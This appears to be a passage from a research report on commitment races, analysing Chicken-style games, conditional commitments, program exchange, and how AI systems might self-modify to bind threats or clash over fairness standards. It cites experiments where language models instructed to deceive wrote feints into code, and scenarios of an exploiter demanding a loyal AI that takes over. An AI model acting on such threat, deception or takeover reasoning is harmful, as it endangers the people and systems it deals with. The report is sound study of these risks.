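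The devices have to avoid circular rules. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues therefore let a device respond to the other player's device, but not to the move that the other device produces. An advertisement, for example, must name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

In Chicken, each player can guarantee itself −1 by refraining. The theorem therefore covers every feasible outcome in which neither player gets less than −1. These include a win for either side, mutual restraint and every division in between. They also include wasteful outcomes, such as a plan in which the players crash 9% of the time and otherwise refrain, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.9. A player who rejected this plan would face a committed opponent and get −1 at best. The theorem shows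 that peace can be an equilibrium, but gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives.

In Kalai and colleagues' proof, each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the plans match, the two numbers together determine which outcome of the plan takes effect. If the plans differ, each player makes its fallback move. In Chicken, the fallback is to commit, because that deters deviations most strongly. Suppose one player submits a plan that gives it 0.5 and the other −0.5, while the other submits a plan for mutual restraint. The plans differ, so both players commit and crash, even though both prefer either plan to a crash and either plan would be an equilibrium if both chose it.

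The original game had the same difficulty, with two pure equilibria and no agreement on which to play. Conditional commitments add many more equilibria to disagree about. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the players to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They expect the two can usually settle on a contract by talking first. That seems reasonable for a house sale, but talk is less reliable when each side gains by insisting on the contract it prefers.

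Clifton's agenda, in the version posted by the Effective Altruism Foundation, suggests that the players could use a theory of fair bargaining to choose a split. Each would commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejected that split, which would give both more than they expect from the mixed equilibrium. With the running payoffs, any split that leaves neither side below −0.1 would qualify. If both apply the same theory to the same estimates, they arrive at the same split and neither carries out its threat.

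Clifton warns that this is brittle, and small differences can break it. Suppose both players use the Nash bargaining solution, which in this game divides the gains over the mixed equilibrium equally. With identical payoffs, each gets 0. But if one player would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, its expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium rises to −0.001, as we saw earlier, and its share of the bargain rises to about 0.05. If that player knows its true loss but the other still thinks it is 10, the first demands 0.05 and the other demands 0. These demands are incompatible, so both carry out their threats over a difference of a twentieth of a win. Clifton suggests the players could commit to a longer bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers, instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it split.

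### A coin toss that both sides follow

Players can use a shared random signal to decide who yields, without committing to obey it. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin in front of both players. On heads, the first player commits and the second refrains, and on tails they do the reverse. Either way, they play one of the game's two pure equilibria, so neither gains by disobeying. They never crash, and each player's expected payoff is 0. Robert Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974.

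The mediator can also tell both players to refrain most of the time, if it gives each its instruction privately. Out of every 11 encounters, it could tell both to refrain nine times, only the first player to commit once, and only the second to commit once. A player told to refrain then knows there is a 10% chance that the other will commit, which is just enough to make refraining as good as committing. If the mediator recommended mutual restraint any more often, a player told to refrain would do better to commit. Mutual restraint and one-sided wins are then about as common as in the mixed equilibrium, but the players never crash.

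For the signal to work, each player must expect the other to follow it. The winner of a coin toss should commit only if it thinks the loser is less than 10% likely to commit anyway. The loser needs much less confidence, because it should refrain if it thinks the winner is more than 10% likely to commit. If one side might not have seen the toss, or might refuse to accept it, the main danger is therefore that the winner will be too confident that the loser will refrain.

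For a coin toss to work, the loser must also prefer yielding to a crash. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does. Neither has a reason to give way, whatever the signal, so each gets 2, although they could average 5 each if chance decided who gave way. Conditional commitments can achieve this because a player who backs out of the agreement also changes what the other's commitment device does. If losing face is worse than a crash, as Russell expected it to become for the nuclear powers, a coin toss alone would fail in the same way.

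Players may still disagree about which signal to use, since each would prefer a coin weighted in its favour. A fair coin is an obvious choice for players in identical positions, much like Schelling's focal points, but real parties can usually find some difference that seems to justify better odds for themselves. They may also distrust whoever tosses the coin.

Kalai and colleagues show how to do without a mediator, using the example of a dispute over something the parties can't divide, such as custody of a child. Each party signs a contract and submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first party wins, and if they differ, the second does. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other picks. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each party publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes,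 and only the party that made the number can easily show which it is.

### Information that is dangerous to reveal

A fair lottery can settle who yields, but it does not help if the parties disagree about how strong each side is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 offers a division, and Country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

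Suppose a war costs each country 10% of the territory's value, and Country 2 would win with probability 70% if strong and 30% if weak. A strong Country 2 will accept no less than 60% of the territory, while a weak one will accept 20%. If Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that Country 2 is strong, it does better to offer 20%. A weak Country 2 accepts this, leaving Country 1 with 80%, but a strong one goes to war. Country 1's expected payoff is 0.62, compared with 0.40 from offering 60%, which either type would accept.

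In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess between two locations, and the losses from a wrong guess would be too large for the attack to be worthwhile. A strong Country 2 may therefore choose war over inspection.

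DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that make disclosure conditional. Country 2 can use one to reveal its information only if Country 1's device commits Country 1 to an agreed division and rules out attacking the weak point. If Country 1 submits any other device, it learns nothing and Country 2 punishes it. With such devices, the two countries can avoid the war. More generally, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect, given its own information, if the others punished it.

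Françoise Forges's earlier *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers private information without verified disclosure. Its theorem applies only to outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about itself, and that condition can rule out every efficient agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because they assume that players can't disclose false information. They describe their result as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. Players must still choose matching commitment devices, so they can still disagree about which agreement to adopt.

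### Learning which agreements to accept

The theorems show which agreements are possible, but not how agents would find them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trains artificial agents to make agreements by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, they must carry out the plan; otherwise, each chooses its action freely.

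The training method accounts for how an agent's proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. One version also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if everyone acted independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when there was no joint commitment. Agents trained independently, and agents that could offer each other payments, learned to defect.

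In another game, one agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no agreement for a single round could benefit both. When agreements could cover several rounds, the agents learned to take turns winning. The method also worked in groups of up to ten, where the agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals to contribute to a shared fund.

The protocol was not tested on Chicken, but we can work out what it would offer there. If two players each expect −0.1 from acting freely, both should accept a plan for mutual restraint. But if each sees only a 5% chance that the other will commit, each expects 0.45 from acting freely and rejects the plan. Both then commit and crash. Rejecting a proposal is still less dangerous than a mismatch between devices that punish deviations, because the rejection does not itself trigger a threat. The protocol also gives agents no way to bind themselves to a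 threat on their own, which is the ability that creates the commitment game.

### Is this the code that will act?

In these experiments, the simulated environment enforced every agreement. Two real parties exchanging programs would each have to check that the other would act on the code it had sent. Clifton's agenda describes two robots that read each other's programs and then move by pressing buttons. If a robot's program does not control which button it presses, the program may output "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect". The agenda calls this a "credibility gap". Tennenholtz's model avoids the gap by assuming that players always carry out the moves their programs select.

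Exchanging programs brings back the original game if neither side can detect false code. Suppose each side shows the other a program that refrains from committing, but either side can secretly commit instead. Being honest then has the same payoffs as refraining, and cheating has the same payoffs as committing, so each side cheats 10% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

Even imperfect checks can discourage cheating. If an honest party commits whenever it detects false code, and the cheat has no time to back down, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the cheat can still retreat and lose only 1, the chance of detection must exceed 50%. But stricter checks may raise more false alarms. If each side independently has a 5% chance of mistaking honest code for false, both commit in error in 0.25% of encounters.

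Clifton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help a party show that its program has a certain property while keeping the rest of the program secret. These are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would still need some link to the machine that controls the threat, because a party could hand over a genuine program and leave the decision to another copy that nobody has inspected. Running both parties' programs on hardware controlled by a trusted third party would help, if they could agree on one and the hardware also controlled their weapons or other means of carrying out threats.

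Genuine code can also be hard to understand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names. Newer models may do better, but these programs came from a public library and nobody wrote them to mislead a reader. With the running payoffs, a party that commits because it reads the other's program as yielding needs to be right more than 90% of the time.

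In a second experiment, the same researchers had language models write programs, then revise them after reading their opponents' previous programs. Only models instructed to deceive wrote feints into their code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using language models to interpret other agents' programs, as a practical approximation to program equilibrium. Approximate interpretation may be good enough for agents working on a shared task, but in Chicken it can cause a crash if both players misread each other's programs.

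Parties may also see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for what the other program might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and made cooperation more common when successful programs spread through a population. It is less clear that partial transparency would help in Chicken, because a party that learns its opponent is likely to yield has more reason to commit.

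Players can also verify each other's actions rather than intentions. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. The steps must be arranged so that neither side gains by stopping, which is not always possible. In the basic commitment game, each party has only one dangerous option to give up, and whoever gives it up first gets −1.

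## Commitment races between AI systems, 2009 to 2026

Conditional commitments and step-by-step disarmament can help two parties only if neither has already bound itself outright. Governments usually need time to bind themselves, but a computer program that can rewrite its own code might do it in a moment, like the people in Schelling's "cross my heart" society. Some researchers therefore expect incompatible commitments to be a greater danger between AI systems than between people. Their argument grew out of a debate about how a program should make decisions if other programs can predict them.

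### Who moves "logically first"

In August 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, were trying to work out how an AI program should make decisions. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a string of data holding all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. This work produced updateless decision theory.

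In most theories of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs after each observation and then chooses the best action. An updateless agent instead chooses the best plan according to the beliefs it started with, called its prior, and keeps to it whatever it later observes. A thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging shows the difference. Someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains you nothing, so an ordinary agent refuses. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a plan to pay was worth $450 on average.

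In Chicken, being updateless can work like throwing out the steering wheel. A driver who plans to drive on even after seeing the other do so beats anyone who can predict this and would rather swerve than crash. But both drivers may reason this way. Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was developing a related theory, discussed the problem as a question of who moves "logically first". A program too simple to predict its opponent can't be swayed by the prediction, so it seems to beat a cleverer program that predicts its move and gives way. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners".

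Yudkowsky doubted that stupid agents would really win. More computing power should never harm a rational agent, he argued, because the agent can always use less of it. He also saw both players' desire to move first as strong evidence that neither will. Other contributors pointed out that moving second is often an advantage, as in rock-paper-scissors or in haggling when neither side knows the market price. Nobody found a general solution.

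### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, gave the difficulty its name and applied it to advanced AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Some agents choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than is usual in moral philosophy. They do not care how their present options arose, for example whether someone created them by making a threat.
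2. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in without retaliating.
3. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless this would invite so many further threats that resisting is better.
4. An agent can therefore control another's behaviour by committing first, so each gains by committing as early as possible.
5. Agents that commit early know less and have had less time to think. Their commitments may be unwise, and may clash with commitments that others made in the same ignorance.

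In the fourth step, "first" means before learning of the other's commitment, not earlier in time. If system A commits on Monday and system B commits on Friday without having heard of A's commitment, neither is first. But if A is a consequentialist and works out on Monday, from what it knows of B's design, that B will never yield, A will plan around this. B has then moved first, even if nobody has built it yet.

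On this view, merely thinking about a rival can put an agent at a disadvantage. The agent may discover that the rival has made a commitment to which it must yield, and wish it had committed before finding out. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be strongest in acausal trade, where parties that cannot communicate each reason about what the other would do and act on the result. If others can follow an agent's reasoning, it cannot bluff, and it has a constant incentive to commit before thinking further. Kokotajlo leaves open whether acausal trade is possible, but the first four steps do not depend on it.

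A consequentialist also has good reasons to wait, since it may regret a commitment made in ignorance. Kokotajlo compares the choice of when to commit to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to take the larger part of a growing pot. Both do better if they keep passing, but each has an incentive to take the larger part just before the other would. Similarly, all the agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could not make that threat binding, but a young AI system might be able to.

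The argument describes how an idealised agent would behave. Kokotajlo introduced it as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", although by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. His real-world examples all involve people. Later work on commitment races also consists of models and thought experiments. Finding out how actual language models respond to threats requires experiments.

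### Two systems that both want to be fair

Two AI systems can clash even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

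Both standards are serious proposals for dividing gains fairly. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can conflict. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the payoffs of two AI systems that both get 0 without a deal, and suppose the best available deals satisfy *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁². The Nash solution maximises *u*₁(1 − *u*₁²), which requires 3*u*₁² = 1, so the first system gets about 0.58 and the second about 0.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires equal payoffs here, because each system's maximum possible payoff is 1. Solving *u* = 1 − *u*² gives each about 0.62. The first system therefore does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second under Nash.

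| First system's standard | Second system's standard | What they demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 0.58 and 0.67 | Agreement |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.62 and 0.62 | Agreement |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.58 and 0.62 | Agreement, with about 0.05 left over |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 0.62 and 0.67 | Clash |

In the last row, a deal that gives the first system 0.62 leaves 0.62 for the second, which accepts no less than 0.67. If each system chose its standard by tossing a coin, they would clash a quarter of the time. If each tended to choose the standard that favours it, as people often do, they would clash more often.

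Each system would lose very little by accepting the other's standard, about 0.04 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If each would lose 10 in a clash, as in the running example, insisting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other also insists is below 0.5%. Even if a clash meant only that there was no deal, that chance would have to be below about 7%.

A system that took the possibility of a rival standard seriously would therefore rarely insist on its own. For the example to end in war, both systems must have overlooked or dismissed that possibility when they committed, which is why Kokotajlo's claim about haste matters. One reader of his post reported seeing groups of people end up permanently punishing each other because they followed slightly different principles of cooperation. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can make the same mistake.

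### Why AI systems might do worse than people

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might make devastating threats or fight ruinous battles over them, even though people seldom do. An AI system could make an extreme commitment just by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Others may not worry about their reputation, because they do not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a sign of weakness. Threats and costly fights also happen among people, especially where no authority keeps order, and Kokotajlo wants AI systems to be less prone to them than people are.

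The opposite claim about reputation could easily be true, because an AI system that deals with millions of people and other systems would have more reason than most individuals to protect its reputation. Altering code may also fail to bind a system if an accomplice can restore the old version in time.

The harm a system can do limits how much its threats can influence a target. A much weaker system could therefore threaten little, and a much stronger one would have little need to bargain. Critics have concluded that commitment races matter mainly between systems of roughly equal power, a situation they consider unlikely. Kokotajlo grants that one system on Earth might become so dominant that bargaining hardly matters.

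### What credibility and disclosure can fix

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton examined more systematically whether greater ability would keep AI systems out of conflict. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can do. Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Building on Fearon's work on the causes of war, he traces costly conflict between rational agents to three main causes.

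| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a party has reason to hide | A country attacks because it wrongly expects the other to give up quickly | Disclosure that others can verify |
| Inability to commit to peace | A country attacks a rival that will soon be stronger and cannot promise restraint | Binding promises |
| Miscoordination | Two parties bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met | Neither of these |

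Clifton lists three more causes. The parties may be unable to divide a prize or draw lots for it. They may settle into an equilibrium when another would be better for both. Or one party may refuse to cooperate because it fears that the other punishes cooperation. Clifton considers the second and third of these unlikely, and argues informally that his whole list is complete.

AI systems may be much better than people at dealing with the first two causes in the table. They could let others inspect copies of themselves. Two systems could also make a "value handshake" by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But Clifton sees several reasons why they might fail to do either. A system could fall behind its rivals if it took too long to design a more transparent successor. AI systems might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another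 or redesign themselves. And some may be too complex for anyone to verify how willing they are to fight.

Even perfect credibility and disclosure would not remove the third cause. An inspection can show which commitments a system has already made, but two systems that bind themselves before the inspection will learn of the clash too late. Clifton argues that agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about others' commitments, however good they are at disclosing their own and making them binding. They could reduce the danger by making their commitments conditional, for example by agreeing to bargain again if the first commitments clash.

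Greater credibility may even make crashes more common. With the payoffs in the running example, a party that can bind itself should always do so if fewer than 10% of its possible opponents can. If 1% of parties have this ability and outsiders cannot tell which, both sides commit and crash in 0.01% of encounters. If 5% have it, they crash in 0.25%. At 10% and above, the parties that can bind themselves start to hold back, and the probability of a crash stays at 1%, a hundred times higher than when 1% of parties have the ability. Clifton warns that making threats more credible could have a similar effect, by encouraging parties to make them more often and increasing the total losses.

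Two agents can behave as if they had made incompatible commitments even if neither chose to commit. This can happen when they want different settlements and each prefers to keep punishing anyone who refuses its own. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder versions also make conflict more likely. Training could produce them by accident. If developers select systems for outscoring their opponents, a system can gain by accepting a lower score to reduce its opponent's by more.

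### Transparency can help or harm

Clifton's 2020 research agenda had already pointed out that transparency has two opposing effects. A country that monitors its rival closely is likely to discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, so the two are less likely to commit in ignorance of each other. But transparency also makes commitment more attractive, because a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. The agenda leaves open which effect is stronger.

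One possible answer follows from the running payoffs. Suppose both sides try to commit, and with probability *t* one of them notices the other's commitment in time and yields. Each is equally likely to yield, so winning 1 and losing 1 cancel out on average. If neither yields, each loses 10, so each side's expected loss when both try is 10(1 − *t*). Each side is then indifferent between trying to commit and refraining when the other tries with probability 1/[10(1 − *t*)]. Once *t* exceeds 90%, trying is always better.

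| Chance that one side notices in time | How often each side tries to commit | Probability of a crash | Expected payoff, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | −0.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 5% | −0.5 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | −1 |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Partial transparency makes a crash more likely because each side commits more often, relying on the other to notice in time. In this example, only monitoring that works more than 99% of the time is safer than none. But if both sides kept committing 10% of the time, any improvement in monitoring would reduce the danger.

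### Would capable systems see it coming?

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that no intelligent system would be so foolish. Even a person can see that the two systems in his example should have chosen a more flexible commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before a system becomes wise. It may understand the danger later, when it is already bound.

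Yudkowsky took the objection further, arguing that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent. A sensible agent would reject an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, whether or not the other side had already committed to it, so nobody could gain by committing first. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably cope. But he was not confident that people would build such agents, since standard theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his narrow sense. An AI system might also pick up consequentialist habits early and be caught in a race before it could improve itself.

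Wei Dai was less sure than either that a good solution exists, even in theory. He wrote that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai could not see how to turn this into a general decision theory. He also thought it plausible that clever agents would simply try to win commitment races as best they could, or would combine racing with trade and cooperation.

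Kokotajlo accepted that there might be no simple algorithm that handles such situations well. He was still fairly optimistic, because real agents rarely start out as pure consequentialists. People have evolved and learned defences against exploitation, such as anger and a sense of fairness, and AI systems may acquire some of their own. The more agents have such defences, the less anyone gains by threatening them. He pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He thought that if several AI systems were as good as people at handling such situations, they would most likely quarrel, perhaps fight a little, and eventually establish a stable order.

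Dai replied that people are bad at resisting threats, and that AI systems which learn from people or defer to them might be no better. Future threats may also be unlike any that people have faced, and an exploiter could demand far more than a human extortionist can. For example, it could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to the exploiter and let that system take over. Kokotajlo conceded that much of the risk he saw came from AI systems that defer to human judgement on such questions. He still considered the overall risk unacceptably high, so the two disagreed more about the likely outcome than about whether the problem deserved work.

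Yudkowsky's answer has another limitation. Refusing unfair demands deters only opponents who take the refusal into account when they choose their demands. It does not deter an opponent who has already committed, expecting others to give in. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in 1984. A man on a desert island is enslaved by someone who has a bomb and always carries out threats. The man frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day his former captor forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he is given a coconut. The man ignores the threat, and the explosion kills them both.

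### Refusing to look

A driver can also wear a blindfold, so as not to see the other driver throw out the steering wheel. If both drivers are blindfolded, neither gains anything by throwing out the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver has decided to act on prior beliefs and hopes that the other driver will notice and adapt. If both drivers expect this to work, they can still crash.

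*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, used the same idea to make a more optimistic argument. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The post mainly argues that there is no real time pressure. A system only needs to commit before it looks at what others have committed to, and it can delay looking for as long as it likes, so it can think carefully first.

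The post also argues that commitments need not be all or nothing. In its example, two systems divide a pie, and each commits to demanding 51% without looking at the other's commitment. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. This leaves each with 47%. Under the same rule, each would get 35% if both demanded 55%, and 20% if both demanded 60%. Every extra point that both demand reduces each side's share by three points. If the demands overlap only slightly, as in the example of the two fairness standards, the result is much milder than the crash in the commitment game.

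Within days, the post's author became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because a system might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. On 16 April, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose a rival has irrevocably committed to an extreme demand without knowing how others will respond. A system would do better to make an exception and give in to this rival, since refusing would only bring a fight. But if systems make this exception, committing blindly to an extreme demand can be the winning strategy after all. The author still thought graduated penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

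### Committing before knowing what is possible

A system can also make a bad commitment because it gives no probability to a possibility it has never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it later becomes aware of such a possibility, a change they call awareness growth.

In one version of Chicken, a driver named Alice faces a predictor who moves first but knows in advance what she will do. A normal predictor swerves if Alice plans to drive on regardless, and drives on if she plans to give way. With the payoffs used in this report, Alice gets 1 against a normal predictor if she plans to drive on and −1 if she plans to give way. A "crazy" predictor drives on whatever Alice plans.

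If Alice knows about both types, her best plan depends on the probability *p* that the predictor is crazy. Driving on regardless has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, while planning to give way always yields −1, so she should plan to drive on if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%. In Macé and colleagues' payoffs, where winning is worth 0 instead of 1, the limit is 10%.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She commits to driving on, expecting the predictor to swerve, but it drives on too. It then occurs to her that the predictor may be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and sticks to its plan, so they crash if the predictor really is crazy. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given the idea at the start, and follows the plan that would have been best given that probability. If Alice is open-minded and decides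 she should have started at 50%, driving on regardless was worth −4.5 on average, so she swerves and loses 1.

But a normal predictor can exploit this. It knows that driving on will make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve, so it drives on and wins. If Alice had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always both follow the plan that is best by its improved prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They also describe a compromise, in which the agent revises its plan unless doing so would leave it open to exploitation. Under that rule, Alice drives on, as the closed-minded agent does. They prefer the fully open-minded version, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

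An agent might instead reserve some probability from the start for possibilities it has not thought of. In the forum discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a co-author agreed that Alice should do this and that it could prevent some bad commitments. The reserve would not settle how she should judge her plan once she thinks of a specific possibility. A small reserve also might not change her plan. If she set aside 5% for unknown reasons why the predictor might drive on regardless, driving on would still be worth 0.45 to her.

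Open-mindedness corrects an agent's oversights but does not make it cautious. Alice will knowingly accept a crash risk of up to 18% if the chance of winning justifies it. Also, in the model, only the predictor can foresee the other's plan. If two updateless agents commit before either can predict the other, they are playing the original commitment game, and they can crash even if neither has overlooked anything.

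*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) defends open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT) and discusses its uses in AI alignment, starting from a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging. But Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded plan easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent that expects to meet rivals who look for such plans would then have a reason to stop revising its own plan before the rivals fix theirs.

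## Limiting the damage when commitments clash, 2017 to 2026

Even an open-minded agent can meet a rival that has already committed itself. Since 2017, researchers have therefore looked for ways to reconcile conflicting demands or to make clashes less destructive. The drawback of making clashes less destructive is that each side then has less reason to avoid them.

### Threats that leave a way out

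Conditional threats, described in the version of Clifton's agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted, are one way to reconcile demands. Clifton calls them "careful commitments" because a party carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a stated split.

If the two sides name incompatible splits, however, both threats take effect. A careful commitment to a split that leaves both sides at 0 is worth 0 if the other side's split is compatible and −10 if it isn't. So it beats the mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1, only if the chance of incompatible splits is below 1%.

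There may also be no split that both sides are sure to accept. Clifton cites a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2011) that when each side's strength is hidden from the other, a settlement that always avoids war must give each side what its strongest possible type would expect from fighting. Suppose each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong one beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equal opponents have even chances. A strong country then expects to win 65% of the time, so the settlement must give each country 65% of the prize, less the cost of a war. The prize is large enough for both shares only if a war would cost each country at least 15% of the prize.

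The longer bargaining procedures that Clifton suggests for mismatched splits include one by the economist Eric van Damme (1986). If two demands conflict, neither side may ask for more in later rounds, and each reapplies its own standard of fairness to the remaining deals. In the earlier example, two AI systems clash because the first uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second uses the Nash solution. The first system initially demands 0.618, but the second's demand leaves the first only 0.577. In the next three rounds, the first system's standard gives it 0.597, 0.587 and 0.582. The gap roughly halves each time, and the second system never has to change its demand.

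But if an excessive opening demand leads only to another round, both sides may as well open high, so some penalty for disagreement has to remain. Suppose each rejected offer creates a 1% risk that the talks collapse and both sides carry out their threats. Rejecting an offer then lowers each side's expected payoff by about 0.1. That is too much to risk for an extra 0.05, but holding out for an extra 0.5 is worthwhile if the other side is more than about 20% likely to give way. The parties must also agree on the procedure beforehand, and each may prefer a different one.

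### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races was to reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. This also works when two parties disagree about what is fair. Suppose the responder in a $10 Ultimatum Game considers $5 each fair, and the proposer asks to keep $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, or about 83%. The proposer can expect slightly less than $5, so gains nothing by asking for more. If the proposer honestly believed that $6 was fair, the two would still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas a responder who always refused unfair offers would get nothing.

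In Chicken, one party may commit to winning 1 when the other considers 0 fair. If the other refuses to yield with probability *r*, the committed party expects (1 − *r*) − 10*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. For a demand of only 0.05, a refusal rate of just over 0.5% is enough to make the expected payoff negative. Two careful commitments that differed by that amount would certainly end in a crash, with each side losing 10, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule each side loses about 0.05 on average.

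The rule still requires a party to hurt itself when it refuses. Once the other side has committed to taking the whole prize, the party loses 1 if it yields and 10 if it refuses. Refusing 9.1% of the time therefore raises its average loss from 1 to about 1.8. An agent that cared only about its present options would always yield, so this policy is itself a commitment.

The refusing party also has to know roughly how much the other side values winning. If victory is worth 2 to the other side instead of 1, the refusal rate has to exceed 16.7%. A party that refuses only 10% of the time would leave such an opponent with an expected gain of 0.8 and would still crash in about one encounter in ten.

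### Threats against something that doesn't matter

Surrogate goals change what an executed threat destroys without changing the demands. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) describes Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob, who may threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice gives herself an additional goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across, and cares about it so intensely that Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, because she now dreads the sphere, but nobody dies if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat.

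People can't easily change what they care about in this way, but developers might build an AI system with such a goal from the start. In Clifton's version, a Target hands its decisions to a representative with a surrogate goal. The table below uses the payoffs of the one-shot threat game. It assumes that threats are credible and that the Threatener loses slightly less by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal, 1.9 instead of 2. The Target's payoff comes first.

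| | No threat | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | 0, 0 | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

The representative behaves as if the 0 in the last cell were −10, although the Target itself loses nothing there. For the Threatener, the last column is as good as the middle one if the Target gives in and slightly better if it refuses. A rational Threatener therefore has no reason to threaten the real goal.

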